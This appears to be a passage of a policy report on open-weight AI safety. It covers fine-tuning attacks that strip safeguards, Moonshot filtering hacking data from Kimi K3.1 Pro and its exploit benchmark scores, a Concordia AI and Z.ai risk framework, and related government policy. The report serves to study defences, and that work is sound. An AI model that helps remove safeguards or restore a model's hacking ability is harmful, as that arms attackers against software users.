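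RAND's summary of the review does not name the successful family. The most likely candidate is gpt-oss, because Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Stephen Casper is also one of the RAND review's four authors. The inference holds only if adversarial fine-tuning is among the four criteria, which seems likely but can't be confirmed from the summary.

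The result doesn't clearly show whether developers followed AISI's guidance. AISI published it eight months into the 16-month review period, so developers had released many of these models before they could have read it. The count also gives every model family equal weight, so it doesn't show how many of the most capable or most popular models developers released without suitable tests.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares policy in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, similarly found large differences in safety practice between developers and no common standard for deciding when or how to publish an advanced model's weights. Bengio and colleagues also say that few developers test under malicious fine-tuning, but this adds little independent support because they cite Paskov and colleagues as one source for this, and Casper worked on both documents.

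Some developers had more basic problems than a lack of tampering tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did refuse most openly malicious hacking requests. Both findings can be true if SaferAI's hacking tasks stated no malicious purpose.

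### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on 24 October 2026, is a prominent example of a leading open-weight developer filtering its training data. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot had found cyber-related text and vulnerability research exercises in both mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that resembles annealing, and reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the material from both stages and kept general programming.

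The company compared the model with a similar version trained without these measures. As The Indian Express reported, the version without them scored 90.5% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. Taken at face value, they mean that the measures doubled the share of problems the model failed:

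(100 − 81.0) ÷ (100 − 90.5) = 2

They also mean that the model still solved about 90% as many problems as it would have otherwise. Moonshot acknowledged that K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor, K3, despite the filtering.

ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* includes a fuller set of benchmark results. The table below shows the hacking results, along with the score for the version without the measures.

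| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| Similar version without the measures | Not given | Not given | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not given | Not given | 85.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | Not given |

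In July, UK AISI and CAISI had measured K3 at 32% on ExploitBench. Testers can get different scores from the same model, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a rise from 32% to 74.7% is too large to ignore. Filtering slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability but didn't stop it.

Moonshot said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit rises whenever the strongest models improve, so a company with that aim can then publish a more dangerous open model and still meet it. The results fit the aim, since K3.1 Pro trails the three closed models in the table on both public benchmarks. On the internal test, the measures also lowered its score below that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which it would otherwise have beaten.

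The filtering also came much later in training than in *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered data from the first stage of pretraining. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, according to ITHome, and K3 had already completed attacks in the institutes' tests. Removing data from later stages can deprive a model of practice and newer material, but it doesn't erase what K3 had already learned. If the lower score mostly reflects missing practice, an attacker might restore the model's performance by training it on public hacking exercises, though OpenAI got only a small improvement when it tried something similar with gpt-oss.

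Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If this is true, a developer in Moonshot's position would have to filter another model's outputs as carefully as web documents.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face on 4 November (5 November in China), as promised. The licence lets people modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, with some conditions for large businesses, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Durability is the most important property of an open-weight safeguard, but news reports mention no outside test of the model after fine-tuning, so the durability of its safeguards is unknown.

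The model's size makes such a test expensive. It has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and they take up about 5.6 terabytes. Even a heavily compressed copy needs about 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100 processors before any training began. Size also hinders attackers, but only weakly, because a single well-equipped group could retrain the model and share the result.

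Moonshot's announced measures covered only hacking. Its K3.1 Pro model scored 80.6 on BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, against 78.9 to 81.9 for the three closed models. The score gives no sign that Moonshot limited the model's general ability in biology, the field in which UK AISI has tested filtering, though the benchmark doesn't measure weapons knowledge.

None of these reports credits institute research for the change. The timing suggests a possible link, because UK AISI and CAISI found in July that K3's safeguards didn't block offensive hacking, and Moonshot announced the filtering three months later. But the company had other reasons to act. Governments and security researchers were increasingly worried about automated attacks, and a week before the announcement China had proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware and restrictions on AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.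 Moonshot must have removed the data before it finished training the model, so the publication of China's proposal is unlikely to have caused the decision, though the company may have anticipated the proposal.

### A framework that credits the institutes

Institute research more clearly influenced *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November and adapts an existing framework for advanced AI to models whose weights anyone can download. Five of its eight authors work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety and governance, and three work at Z.ai. Z.ai's involvement matters because the British and American institutes can't compel it to do anything.

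In their chapter on reducing risk, Tse and colleagues cite AISI's guidance eight times, on subjects including data curation, staged release and documentation. They rely on *Deep Ignorance* for their view that filtering is among the most durable defences, and on the tampering study by Che and colleagues for their advice on testing. They also cite a NIST report from March 2026 on the difficulty of monitoring AI systems after release. Casper, of UK AISI, gave them feedback on the text. Unlike the timing of Moonshot's announcement, these citations show that the guidance and the research behind it reached a major Chinese developer.

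Their main rule is that developers should judge an open-weight model by the abilities a well-resourced attacker could extract through fine-tuning. They consider worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before release, which is close to what AISI had asked for. They also want developers to estimate the safety gap before training starts, because the evidence they cite suggests that the gap widens as models grow. They advise repeating the affected tests after any material change to the training data, methods, tools or form of release.

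Under the framework, developers weigh four factors to decide how much risk is acceptable: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. They then place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can release a green model with open weights and standard precautions. A yellow model needs restricted or gradual release, and developers should suspend the release of a red one. The framework gives no formula for combining the four factors, so developers have to set the limits by judgement.

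Safeguard durability matters most in the yellow zone, because a developer that publishes the weights gives up the customer checks and prompt filters that would otherwise control this level of risk. Tse and colleagues say estimates of the remaining risk should therefore carry wider uncertainty than for closed models. They note that some unlearning methods have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

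The framework overstates the evidence for filtering. Tse and colleagues cite three studies for the claim that filtered models resist adversarial fine-tuning much better than models with defences added later. *Deep Ignorance* supports the claim. The filtered model from the 2025 paper by Maini and colleagues was only slightly more resistant when O'Brien and colleagues attacked it. Anthropic's filtering study reports what the models knew before any tampering. Tse and colleagues do not mention the experiments on protein and DNA models, which gave much less encouraging results. They do warn that a filtered model can use hazardous text supplied in a prompt, and that filtering should be one defence among several.

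Another weakness is that models "well below the frontier" need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by developers. Tse and colleagues don't define "well below", so developers can dispute which models qualify. As closed models improve, a model of any fixed ability also moves into this category, even though it is as dangerous as before. They partly allow for this by asking developers to review whether a series of acceptable releases has added up to an unacceptable risk.

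Z.ai had already put one of the framework's recommendations into practice. Citing the model's potential for misuse, it first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, who evaluated it in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This matches the advice on staged deployment that AISI gave about a year before the release. Tse and colleagues use the release as an example but don't say that AISI's guidance prompted it. They also don't say whether the partners retrained the model, so it is unclear whether the partners tested the durability of its safeguards.

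In the framework, Z.ai does not promise to filter its training data or to publish worst-case tests of its next model. The framework is evidence of influence on the developer's recommendations. The company's later releases will show whether that influence extends to its practices.

### Effects on government policy

Institute research has had less visible effect on law and regulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. As Tse and colleagues summarise it, providers of open models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties could lead a developer to test its safeguards by fine-tuning the model, but Tse and colleagues mention no minimum amount of tampering that a safeguard must withstand. The European Commission published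 the code in July 2025, before both *Deep Ignorance* and AISI's guidance, so neither can have influenced the original text.

The code also treats anyone whose modifications significantly change a model's abilities or its systemic risk as the model's provider, with a provider's duties. A company that retrains an open model for its own products has good reason to comply, but an anonymous user who strips out the safeguards and uploads the result probably won't, so the rule can't substitute for safeguards that are hard to remove.

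China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules. According to Tse and colleagues, these would cover specifying prohibited uses and telling users about risks and their security responsibilities. Like the draft export controls, the rules address what people do with AI technology. Neither Tse and colleagues nor the press reports connect them to research by the British or American institutes.

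At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026 where UK AISI gave evidence, Sarah Edwards, an MP, said she wasn't clear why developers need to train models on everything in the world. She suggested that models built for specific public sector tasks would be easier to contain. Her question shows that politicians are now discussing limits on training data, but it isn't a change in policy, and she didn't credit the filtering research. Her proposal also differs from filtering, which removes one subject from a general-purpose model. A model for one public service would need far less breadth. A government could ask for such a model when buying AI for its own use, but developers could still publish general models for everyone else.
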